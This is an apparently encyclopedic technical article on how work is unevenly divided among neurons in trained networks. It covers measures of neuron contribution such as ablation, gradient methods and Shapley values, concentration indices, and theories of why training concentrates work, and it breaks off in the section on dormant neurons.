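# Uneven division of computational work among neurons in neural networks, and what it means for interpreting them

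## What a neuron's contribution is and how it is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In a trained network, the neurons usually share the work unevenly. The output depends heavily on some neurons and hardly at all on others, and many matter only for certain inputs or for one part of the output. This unevenness matters for interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, because it affects which neurons are worth studying and what researchers can infer from them. Describing the unevenness requires a way to measure how much a neuron contributes, and the several measures in use can give quite different results for the same network.

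### Layers, activations and training

The input layer of a network holds the raw numbers, for example the brightness of every pixel in an image or the two coordinates of a point on a plane. The output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are the hidden layers. A hidden neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and a single output, the whole computation fits on one line:

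$$h_j(x) = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad y(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\, h_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and the bias of neuron $j$, $h_j$ is its activation, and $v_j$ is the weight on that activation in the output. Deeper networks repeat the first step, using the activations of one layer as the inputs of the next. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, researchers usually count a whole filter (or channel) as one neuron. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations instead of a single number.

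The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs on example data move away from the desired ones. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each weight. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the output of the network as a whole. The procedure does not assign particular tasks to particular neurons, so two neurons may well end up doing the same thing, or one may end up doing nothing.

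### Activation and contribution

A neuron that responds strongly does not necessarily have a strong effect on the output, so ranking neurons by their activations can be misleading. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, explain this with a distinction from neuroscience between a neuron's receptive field, which is the inputs that drive it, and its projective field, which is its effect on later stages. A neuron's activation reflects only its receptive field, whereas its contribution combines the two. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the output, while one with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of −2 subtracts 2. Activation alone is also not enough to tell whether a neuron supports or opposes a given answer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan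 (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, note that a ReLU activation is never negative, although the neuron can influence the output in either direction.

In the network with one hidden layer, neuron $j$ contributes $v_j h_j(x)$ to the output at input $x$. Removing the neuron changes the output by exactly this amount, whichever other neurons are present. All the measures below agree in this case if they use an activation of zero as the baseline. They diverge when something nonlinear, such as another hidden layer or the performance measure itself, lies between the neuron and the quantity of interest. For example, accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right, changes only when one output score overtakes another, so contributions to accuracy do not add up even when contributions to the scores do.

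A neuron's contribution to a single input can also differ from its average contribution. A neuron that raises the output by 0.5 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half has an average contribution of zero, though it affects every input. A similar cancellation can occur within a single image, where one filter can help at some positions and hinder at others. Melander and colleagues therefore add up the filter's positive and negative contributions separately as well as together.

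### Removing one neuron at a time

The most direct test of a neuron's importance is to disable it and see what changes, a procedure that researchers call ablation. If $N$ is the set of all neurons and $V(S)$ is the performance of the network when only the neurons in the set $S$ are working, then the leave-one-out score of neuron $i$ is

$$L_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Scoring $n$ neurons takes $n + 1$ evaluations of the network on the test data, one for the intact network and one for each ablation. A neuron's score is how much performance the network would lose if that neuron alone failed, or if an engineer deleted it to shrink the network.

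Disabling a neuron means replacing its activation with another number. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. These methods can give different results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. For example, a neuron whose activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the input carries almost no information. Mean ablation leaves the output nearly unchanged, but zero ablation lowers the activation by about five, which shifts everything downstream and may ruin the output. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a pared-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well under zero ablation,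 because zeros can give later components inputs unlike those they received in training.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses the mean for a related reason: it stops information from flowing through a filter while preserving the average signal the layer sends on. However, averaging the activations of several neurons can give a combination that the network never produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, passes on an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always lie on a circle, but their mean is its centre. Resampling avoids values that a single neuron never produces, but the inserted value may contradict what the rest of the network has computed about the actual input.

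In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two effects of replacing an activation. The replacement deletes the information that the activation carried about the input, which is the effect an analyst wants to measure, but it may also insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. They propose inserting whichever constant damages performance least, arguing that any further damage from another uninformative value must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation caused, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. The components were attention heads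 (parts of a language model that move information between words) and whole blocks of neurons, so the percentages may not hold for single neurons, but they suggest that most of a conventional ablation score can be an artefact of the replacement. Because the best constant is optimised on a particular task, it can still convey something about that task, even if it conveys nothing about the particular input. The optimisation also requires extra computation.

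In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat every replacement value as a dose. They take pairs of inputs with opposite correct answers and place the replacement value on a scale where +1 is the neuron's original activation, −1 is its activation on the partner input and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Replacing the 4 with the midpoint, 3, removes the distinction between the two. Replacing it with an overall mean of 3.5 is a dose of +0.5 and removes only half of the distinction, while replacing it with zero is a dose of −3, far beyond the false statement's value. Because the two activations vary from pair to pair, the dose from a fixed replacement value varies too, so an average ablation score mixes interventions of unequal strength.

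### Redundancy and compensation

Leave-one-out scores also miss neurons that have a substitute, whatever replacement is chosen. Mueller explains this with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks arrive together and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so testing the throws one at a time makes neither look like a cause. Two neurons in a network can be redundant in the same way if each is enough to drive a later neuron to its upper limit, since removing one of them then changes little. Mueller notes that, at the time of writing, nobody had demonstrated this strict kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that when several components push towards the same result, their effects are often additive, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

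There is firmer evidence for backups, which become active only when another component fails. The best-known case again involves the sentences about Mary and John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help to write the correct name into the output. Ablating all three lowers the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. When the three heads and their eight backups are ablated together, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same single-ablation effect of zero, so no score based only on those quantities can distinguish them. The proof does not establish how often this happens in practice.

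Their remedy is to remove a known set of components first, then rank the rest by how much each one's ablation effect grows. On the heads just described, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The analyst must already know which components to remove first, so the method is limited to cases where part of the mechanism is known.

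Ahmad and colleagues argue that some apparent compensation has a simpler explanation. Suppose that one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and that a later neuron responds to its signal by subtracting 2. Ablating the earlier neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 3. The drop is smaller than 5 because the later neuron no longer has a signal to oppose, not because a backup has switched on. In tests on four language models, 68 of 81 later components responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the dose of the earlier signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The sample included only components with a visible effect on words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. A leave-one-out score therefore measures a neuron's net effect. In the example, 3 is the correct forecast of what deletion would do, but it understates the 5 that the neuron itself adds.

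### Scores based on gradients

In a network with many thousands of neurons, ablating them one by one is slow, and gradients offer a cheap substitute. Activation times gradient is the product

$$h_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

where the second factor states how fast the output $y$ changes as the activation $h_j$ changes. A single forward pass through the network and a single backward pass deliver this number for every neuron at once, for a given input. The product estimates what zero ablation would do, on the assumption that the output responds to the activation along a straight line. Where everything downstream is linear, the estimate is exact.

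Activation times gradient can be badly wrong where the output does not change linearly with the activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ receives no credit even though it has raised the output from 0 to 1. The measure can also give too much credit. In an example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 1.1, and the next layer subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The output is 0.1, but the activation times the gradient is 1.1, eleven times the output.

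Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids both errors by collecting gradients along a path. The analyst chooses a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, for instance a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$. Input number $i$ then receives the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the distance that this input has travelled:

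$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the function that flattens out, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the credit is their product, 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the credits of all inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from the baseline. This property is called completeness.

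This formula concerns inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues extend it to hidden neurons under the name of conductance. As the input moves along the path, each hidden activation changes with it, and at every small step the neuron earns the change in its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

$$C_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

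The conductances of the neurons in one hidden layer again add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This sum holds for each layer separately, so it makes no sense to add conductances across layers. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that conductance equals integrated gradients applied directly to a hidden layer, which allows a faster implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 calls to the network per input, while Melander and colleagues use 10 steps. A drawback of the method is that it depends on the baseline. A neuron whose activation stays constant all the way from the black image to the real one has a conductance of zero, even if the output would collapse without it. Gradients also require a smooth quantity, such as an output score or a loss, so the method cannot be applied to accuracy, which changes in jumps.

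Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the effects of actual removal. In a network that classifies photographs, they took the ten filters each method ranked highest for each of 100 sample images and ablated them one at a time. The correlation with the ablation effects was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient and 0.07 for raw activation. The higher correlation for activation times gradient does not show that it is a better score than conductance. As Dhamdhere and colleagues caution, removing one filter is much like taking a gradient in a single large step, so the test favours gradients by construction. It also misses redundancy, as single ablations do in general. The near-zero correlation for raw activation is more informative than the difference between the other two.

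### The Shapley value

If the trouble with leave-one-out scores is that they consider each neuron only in the company of all the others, one response is to consider it in every possible company. The Shapley value does this. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. When neurons are the players and $V(S)$ is again the performance of the network with only the neurons in $S$ at work, the Shapley value of neuron $i$ is

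$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the improvement from adding neuron $i$ to the group $S$. If we assemble the network by adding neurons one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front of the brackets is the probability that the neurons added before neuron $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The Shapley value is therefore the average improvement from adding neuron $i$, taken over all possible orders.

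Its appeal lies in a uniqueness result. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four axioms that jointly single out this way of dividing credit:

- Efficiency: the values of all neurons sum to the total that the full set achieves (counted from the performance with every neuron ablated).
- Symmetry: two neurons that bring the same improvement to every group receive the same value.
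- Dummy player: a neuron that never improves any group receives zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two performance measures together, each neuron's values add up too.

The axioms determine how to divide the credit only after $V$ has been chosen. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which applies the same formula to input features, treats the definition of the value function as a central question. For neurons, that definition includes the choice of replacement values. Dixit and colleagues use zeros and Ghorbani and Zou use means, so their Shapley values for the same network could differ for that reason alone. Dropping or changing an axiom also allows other reasonable divisions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two throughout and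 only its changes affect the output. The Shapley value assigns one half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

A neuron's Shapley value can be calculated exactly only in the smallest networks, because $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups. In larger networks, researchers sample random orderings of the neurons. For each ordering, they start from the intact network, ablate the neurons in that order, and record the drop in performance at each step. Averaging a neuron's drops over many orderings gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. Each ordering requires about $n$ evaluations of the network.

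Ghorbani and Zou add two shortcuts. They stop working through an ordering once removing neurons has pushed performance below a fixed threshold, and count all later drops as zero. They also use a bandit algorithm, which keeps a confidence interval for each neuron and continues sampling only the neurons that it cannot yet place inside or outside the top $k$. On a network with 2,976 filters, the plain method needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters and produced nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.988). Stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same two shortcuts. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) reduces the noise by pairing each ordering with its reverse, so that a neuron that comes early in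 one run comes late in the other.

Even with sampling, Shapley values take a long time to compute. Dixit and colleagues analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that contains 256 subnetworks called experts. The computation used 1,000 sampled orderings of the experts and took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor. A perhaps more serious objection is that each ordering passes through networks that lack a quarter, half or nearly all of their neurons, and nobody uses such networks in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that unnatural combinations of input pixels may be unlike anything in the training data and may lead to artefacts. This concern seems to apply at least as strongly to hidden neurons. A Shapley value describes a neuron's average usefulness across many damaged networks, which may not match its role in the intact one.

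### From one number to a map

So far $V$ has been a single number. Many networks output something larger, such as an image, and a single score per neuron doesn't show which parts of that output the neuron affects. Dixit and colleagues therefore let $V(S)$ be the entire output. In their example, a network generates 32 colour images of faces, and $V(S)$ is an array with one entry for each pixel in each of the three colour channels of each image. The bracket in the Shapley formula is then the entry-by-entry difference between two such arrays, and the average over orderings is an array of the same shape, which they call a Shapley mode. For each neuron it gives a heatmap with one value per output pixel, positive where adding the neuron raises the pixel's value on average and negative where it lowers it.

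This is legitimate because Shapley values are additive. Each pixel defines a separate game with its own Shapley values, and the sum of a neuron's map over all pixels equals its Shapley value for the summed brightness. The extension needs no additional runs of the network, since every run produces all the pixels, but it takes much more memory. A filter that darkens a region by a large amount has a large negative contribution there, whether or not the darkening makes the face more realistic. For a network that approximates a function of two coordinates, the same method gives each neuron one value per point of the input plane, and one can check by eye on the resulting map whether the neuron contributes in only one region.

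### How concentrated is the work?

Given a contribution $c_i$ for each neuron, it is often convenient to summarise the unevenness of the whole set in a single figure. Dixit and colleagues define an index of distributed computation. They square the contributions, so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel, turn the squares into shares that sum to 1, and compute the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. Dividing by the largest possible entropy, $\log n$, confines the result to the range from 0 to 1:

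$$p_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}, \qquad D = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

The index is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and 0 if a single neuron contributes everything. Melander and colleagues use the Hoyer sparsity index, which runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for a single contributor. It rests on the ratio between the sum of the absolute contributions and the square root of the sum of their squares, and in its usual form it reads

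$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |c_i| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The two indices can give different impressions of the same network at intermediate values. If 20 of 200 neurons contribute equally and the other 180 contribute nothing, the Hoyer index is 0.74, which suggests strong concentration, but $D$ is 0.57, which a reader might take for a fairly even spread. The difference comes from the logarithm in $D$. Adding another 200 idle neurons lowers $D$ to 0.50, although the same 20 neurons still do the same work, so comparisons between networks of different sizes need care. Because contributions are squared, a neuron with three times the contribution of another receives nine times its share, and a neuron that harms performance counts as much as one that helps by the same amount.

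### Three neurons, two verdicts

Any peculiarity in the contributions also affects an index of this kind. A network with three neurons, A, B and C, shows how much this can matter. With all three ablated, its accuracy is 0.1. A and B are duplicates, so either alone adds 0.6 and the second adds nothing more. C adds 0.2 regardless of the others, so the intact network has an accuracy of 0.9.

Leave-one-out ablation gives A a score of 0, because B makes up for its loss, and gives B a score of 0 for the same reason. C scores 0.2, which is all of the measured contribution, so $D$ is 0. For the Shapley value, A contributes 0.6 when it is added before B and nothing when it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orderings, so A receives 0.3, as does B, while C receives 0.2. These sum to 0.8, the full improvement over the ablated network. The squares are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04, the shares are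 about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, and $D$ is about 0.95. The network is therefore nearly even by Shapley value, but fully concentrated by leave-one-out ablation, which assigns the whole contribution to C, the neuron with the lowest Shapley value.

Gradient methods do not work on accuracy, but they can be applied to a continuous score with the same structure. Let the score be $0.6 \cdot \min(a + b, 1) + 0.2\,c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the activations of A, B and C, and all equal 1. Because $a + b$ is already above the limit of 1, the gradient with respect to either is zero, and activation times gradient gives the same result as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, starting from a baseline where all three activations are 0, give A and B credit over the first half of the path, before the limit takes effect, and the totals match the Shapley values.

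| Measure | Use it to find out | Cost for n neurons | A, B, C | D | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (zero ablation) | what the loss of this neuron alone would do | n + 1 evaluations on the test data | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | how the output reacts to a slight weakening of the neuron | one forward and one backward pass per input | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | how the neurons of a layer jointly account for the change from a baseline | roughly 10 to 300 forward and backward passes per input | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
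| Shapley value | how much the neuron adds on average across all groups of neurons | about n evaluations per sampled ordering, with many orderings | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Even these figures can change with the replacement value. If the three activations equal 1 on every input, their means are also 1, so mean ablation changes nothing and every leave-one-out score is zero, including C's.

Shapley values do not show whether neurons are redundant. Three independent neurons that add 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 would receive the same values as A, B and C. If one of the two neurons valued at 0.3 were deleted, the independent network would lose 0.3, while the network with duplicates would lose nothing. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal such dependencies, and suggest analysing pairs. The network with duplicates loses 0.6 when A and B are removed together but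 nothing when either is removed alone, which shows that they are duplicates. However, a layer of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs to test, and testing pairs would still miss a function that three neurons can each perform on their own.

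## Theory: why training divides the work unevenly

Training usually divides work unevenly among neurons, even though the basic loss does not favour any particular division. Theorists have found several reasons for this: a penalty on large weights, competition between neurons early in training, neurons that switch off and stop learning, and the shape of the function that the network has to fit. Most of the mathematics concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, where theorists can follow each neuron's weights in detail.

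### Weight decay

Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights to the loss. The most common one, weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For a network with one hidden layer, training then minimises

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\|w_j\|^2 + v_j^2\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and $\|w_j\|$ is the length of the neuron's vector of incoming weights. Squaring makes large weights disproportionately expensive, so one might expect weight decay to even out the neurons rather than eliminate any of them.

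For ReLU neurons the opposite happens, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Suppose we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weight by $c$. The neuron's contribution $v_j h_j(x)$ stays the same at every input, but the penalty changes. Its smallest possible value is

$$\min_{c>0}\; \frac{1}{2}\left(c^2\|w\|^2 + \frac{v^2}{c^2}\right) = |v|\,\|w\|$$

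which it reaches when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. For example, a neuron with $\|w\| = 4$ and $v = 1$ has a penalty of 8.5 (times $\lambda$). Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing one brings the penalty down to 4 without any effect on the output.

At the optimum, the total penalty is therefore $\lambda \sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\|$. The product $|v_j|\,\|w_j\|$ is the steepest slope that neuron $j$ can add to the output, and we can call it the neuron's strength. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proves that an L2 penalty on the squares of all the weights is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the strengths of the neurons. *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* (2021) uses the same rescaling for neurons in deep ReLU networks.

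L1 penalties tend to set quantities to exactly zero. As a strength approaches zero, shrinking it further reduces a squared penalty by less and less, but keeps reducing an L1 penalty at the same rate. In an example adapted from *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020), a single neuron of strength $s$ receives the input 1 and should output 1, and training minimises $(1 - s)^2 + s$. The best strength is 0.5. If the target is 0.4 instead, the best strength is exactly 0, because any positive strength would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. With a penalty of $s^2$ in place of $s$, the best strength would be 0.2. Weight decay can thus remove neurons that help only a little, while keeping stronger ones.

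However, the penalty depends on the total strength in a given direction, not on how many neurons supply it. If we replace a neuron with $m$ copies and divide all their weights by $\sqrt{m}$, each copy makes $1/m$ of the original contribution, and both the output and the total penalty stay the same. A layer of 100 neurons could therefore produce the same output with one working neuron and 99 idle ones, or with 100 identical neurons that each do a hundredth of the work. The index of distributed computation is 0 for the first layer and 1 for the second, but the weight decay penalty is the same for both.

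The penalty does discourage variety in the neurons' directions. Suppose two neurons switch on for exactly the same training inputs, both have positive outgoing weights and a strength of 1, and their incoming weight vectors are at right angles. A single neuron that points along the sum of the two vectors gives the same combined output on the training data with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, instead of 2. The saving disappears only when the two neurons are parallel. Wang and colleagues show that in any network where gradient descent with weight decay could come to rest, neurons are parallel if they switch on for the same training inputs and their outgoing weights have the same sign. They also show that one can merge these parallel neurons along a path on which the penalised loss stays constant.

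Even the number of directions may not be small. Neyshabur and colleagues note that some optimal network always has at most $n + 1$ neurons for $n$ training examples, but this limit is weak when $n$ is in the millions, and other optimal networks can be larger. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) examines networks whose input is a single number. The output of such a network is a chain of straight segments, and a neuron adds one bend at $x = -b/w$, where the slope changes by $v|w|$. Weight decay penalises the total absolute change of slope, and many different curves can have the same total.

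Straight lines joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) have slopes of 1, 3 and 5, so they form two bends with a slope change of 2 each. A curve that keeps a slope of 1 until $x = 1.5$ and then has a slope of 5 also passes through all four points, with a single bend of 4. So does a curve with bends of 1, 2 and 1 at $x = 1$, 1.5 and 2. The slope changes total 4 in each case, and the same total could be split into smaller bends across any number of neurons.

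Nakhleh and Nowak propose to penalise each strength raised to a power $p$ below 1. With $p = 0.5$, the penalty is 2 for the single bend in the example and about 2.83 for the pair, so it favours concentration. They prove that, for a single input number and a small enough $p$, the best solution under this penalty also has the fewest possible neurons. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) proves that, under a suitable penalty of a similar type, every local optimum has no more neurons than there are data points. These guarantees do not apply to ordinary weight decay. Including the biases in the penalty resolves some ties, since bends far from zero are then penalised more, and Nakhleh and Nowak cite a proof that this yields the fewest bends for certain data sets. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) derives another penalty that covers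 the biases, but calls for further study of it in both theory and practice.

### Competition between neurons that start small

Training can divide the work unevenly without any penalty. If the random starting weights are very small, the output is close to zero everywhere, and the error on each training input is practically the target itself. While this lasts, the neurons have almost no effect on one another's training, and one can calculate the growth of each separately. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, do this for gradient descent with very small steps. They treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With a squared loss, let $e_k$ be the target minus the output for training input $x_k$, and for a given neuron define

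$$d = \sum_{k:\ \text{neuron on}} e_k\, x_k$$

This vector sums the inputs that switch the neuron on, each multiplied by the error that remains there. The weights then change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = w \cdot d, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = v\, d$$

The outgoing and incoming weights each grow in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially. If $v$ and $w$ start with equal lengths, their lengths stay equal and grow as $e^{gt}$. For a neuron with a positive outgoing weight, the rate $g$ is the component of $d$ along the neuron's direction (for a negative one, the sign is reversed). The rate is high if the neuron is active on inputs where large errors remain and its weights point the right way to reduce them. The neuron's contribution is a product of two factors that each grow at this rate, so it grows as $e^{2gt}$.

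Small differences in growth rate soon become large differences in size. If two neurons start with equal weights that grow exponentially at rates of 1.0 and 0.8, then at time 10 their weights differ by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and their contributions differ by a factor of about 55.

The gap between the two neurons' contributions depends on how long the exponential phase lasts, which depends on the size of the starting weights. In the example, the faster neuron's weights grow about 22,000-fold by time 10, which is possible only if they start out tiny. Suppose the phase ends when the faster neuron's weights reach a size of 1. If both neurons start at 0.00001, the slower one's weights are then 10 times smaller, and it contributes 100 times less. If they start at 0.01, the faster neuron contributes only about 6 times as much as the slower one, and if they start at 0.5, 1.3 times as much.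 Large starting weights also give the network a sizeable random output, which a wide network can correct by slightly adjusting many neurons. Wang and colleagues recount a finding that, in very wide networks of this kind, almost no hidden neuron moves from its starting values to learn a useful feature. The contributions after training then largely reflect the random start.

As a neuron grows, its incoming weight vector also rotates towards a direction in which it grows faster. Only a limited number of such directions exist for given data, so many neurons end up with parallel weight vectors. Maennel and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 hidden neurons and five points at $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, with targets alternating between 1 and 0. A network that started with small weights usually produced the simple zigzag of straight lines between the points. Its bends first moved and lined up with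 one another while the loss hardly changed, and then the loss fell. The same network with larger starting weights produced an arbitrary-looking curve through the five points. In another test, they drew training points from a W-shaped function made of five straight pieces, and the bends gathered at its corners. The complexity of the result depended on the function, not on the number of training points.

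Once a neuron or a parallel group has become large, it reduces the error, and this changes the growth rates of all the others. Neurons that could only do the same job lose their incentive to grow, in the sense that $d$ has shrunk for them, while neurons suited to the remaining error continue. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this into an algorithm with two alternating steps:

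1. Each small neuron grows and turns so that its output matches the remaining error more closely, until one of them becomes large enough to affect the network's output.
2. The large neurons, including the new one, adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new remaining error, and the small neurons start again from there.

The algorithm predicts a loss curve shaped like a staircase, with a long plateau before each new neuron takes effect and a sharp drop afterwards. Kunin and colleagues tested it on a network with 18 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 20, which is like adding hours on a 20-hour clock. They encoded the numbers with a pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last, and the neurons formed groups, each handling one wave. According to the theory, the minimum time before the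 network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes that minimum about eight times as long.

Which neurons grow largest also depends on chance. If two ReLU neurons are equally well aligned but start at sizes of 0.001 and 0.002, the larger one needs about 10% less time to reach a size of 1, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting size. In the modular addition network, the hidden neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and the time is roughly inversely proportional to the starting size, so a neuron that starts twice as large needs only half as long. A neuron's large contribution may therefore show that its function matters, but which neuron performs that function can depend on the random start. Parallel neurons all grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes also reflect their sizes when they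 became parallel.

The theory has limits. Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches gradient descent only for a simplified linear network with vanishingly small starting weights. They note that it covers only two-layer networks and that real loss curves often have no visible steps. In some cases, training from infinitely small weights fails. Maennel and colleagues give an example in which all targets are positive and all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Every neuron that remains active then turns towards the same direction, so the network can do no more than a single neuron. If the starting weights are small but finite, some neurons keep other directions and can grow later. In an experiment on handwritten digits, an algorithm that added neurons one at a time performed about as well as ordinary training when there were many examples, but clearly differently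 when there were few. Competition among neurons that start with small weights therefore does not fully describe gradient descent.

### Neurons that switch off and stop learning

Dead neurons never take part in this competition. A neuron is dead if the sum that enters its ReLU is negative for every training input. Its activation is then always zero, and so is the gradient for each outgoing weight, which is proportional to the activation. The gradients for the incoming weights are also zero, because the ReLU is flat where its input is negative. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, a neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −2 receives sums between −2 and −1, so no small change in its weights would affect the loss.

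A neuron can start out dead or become so during training. In the 50-neuron example of *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), the neurons split into three sets early in training: one aligned with the positive examples, one aligned with the negative examples, and one inactive on all the data. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) examines where the bends fall in trained networks with a single numeric input, and suggests that large training steps may push some bends outside the range of the data, leaving those neurons inactive within that range.

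Layers that receive the outputs of other ReLU neurons face an additional risk. These outputs are never negative, so their average is above zero and adds a constant offset to the sum that enters each neuron of the next layer. If this offset is strongly negative and the inputs vary little, the neuron is off for all of them. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports that an earlier study could predict the share of neurons dead at the start of training from this offset, and that subtracting the average of the inputs largely removed the dead neurons. The evidence on neurons that die later is less settled. Another study it cites found that subtracting the average does little against dead neurons, and that layer normalisation, which both centres and rescales a layer's values, helps mainly by rescaling.

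Much of the recent literature counts dormant neurons, a broader category. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts a definition that Sokar and colleagues introduced in 2023. They compare a neuron's average activation over the inputs with the average for its layer of $H$ neurons:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

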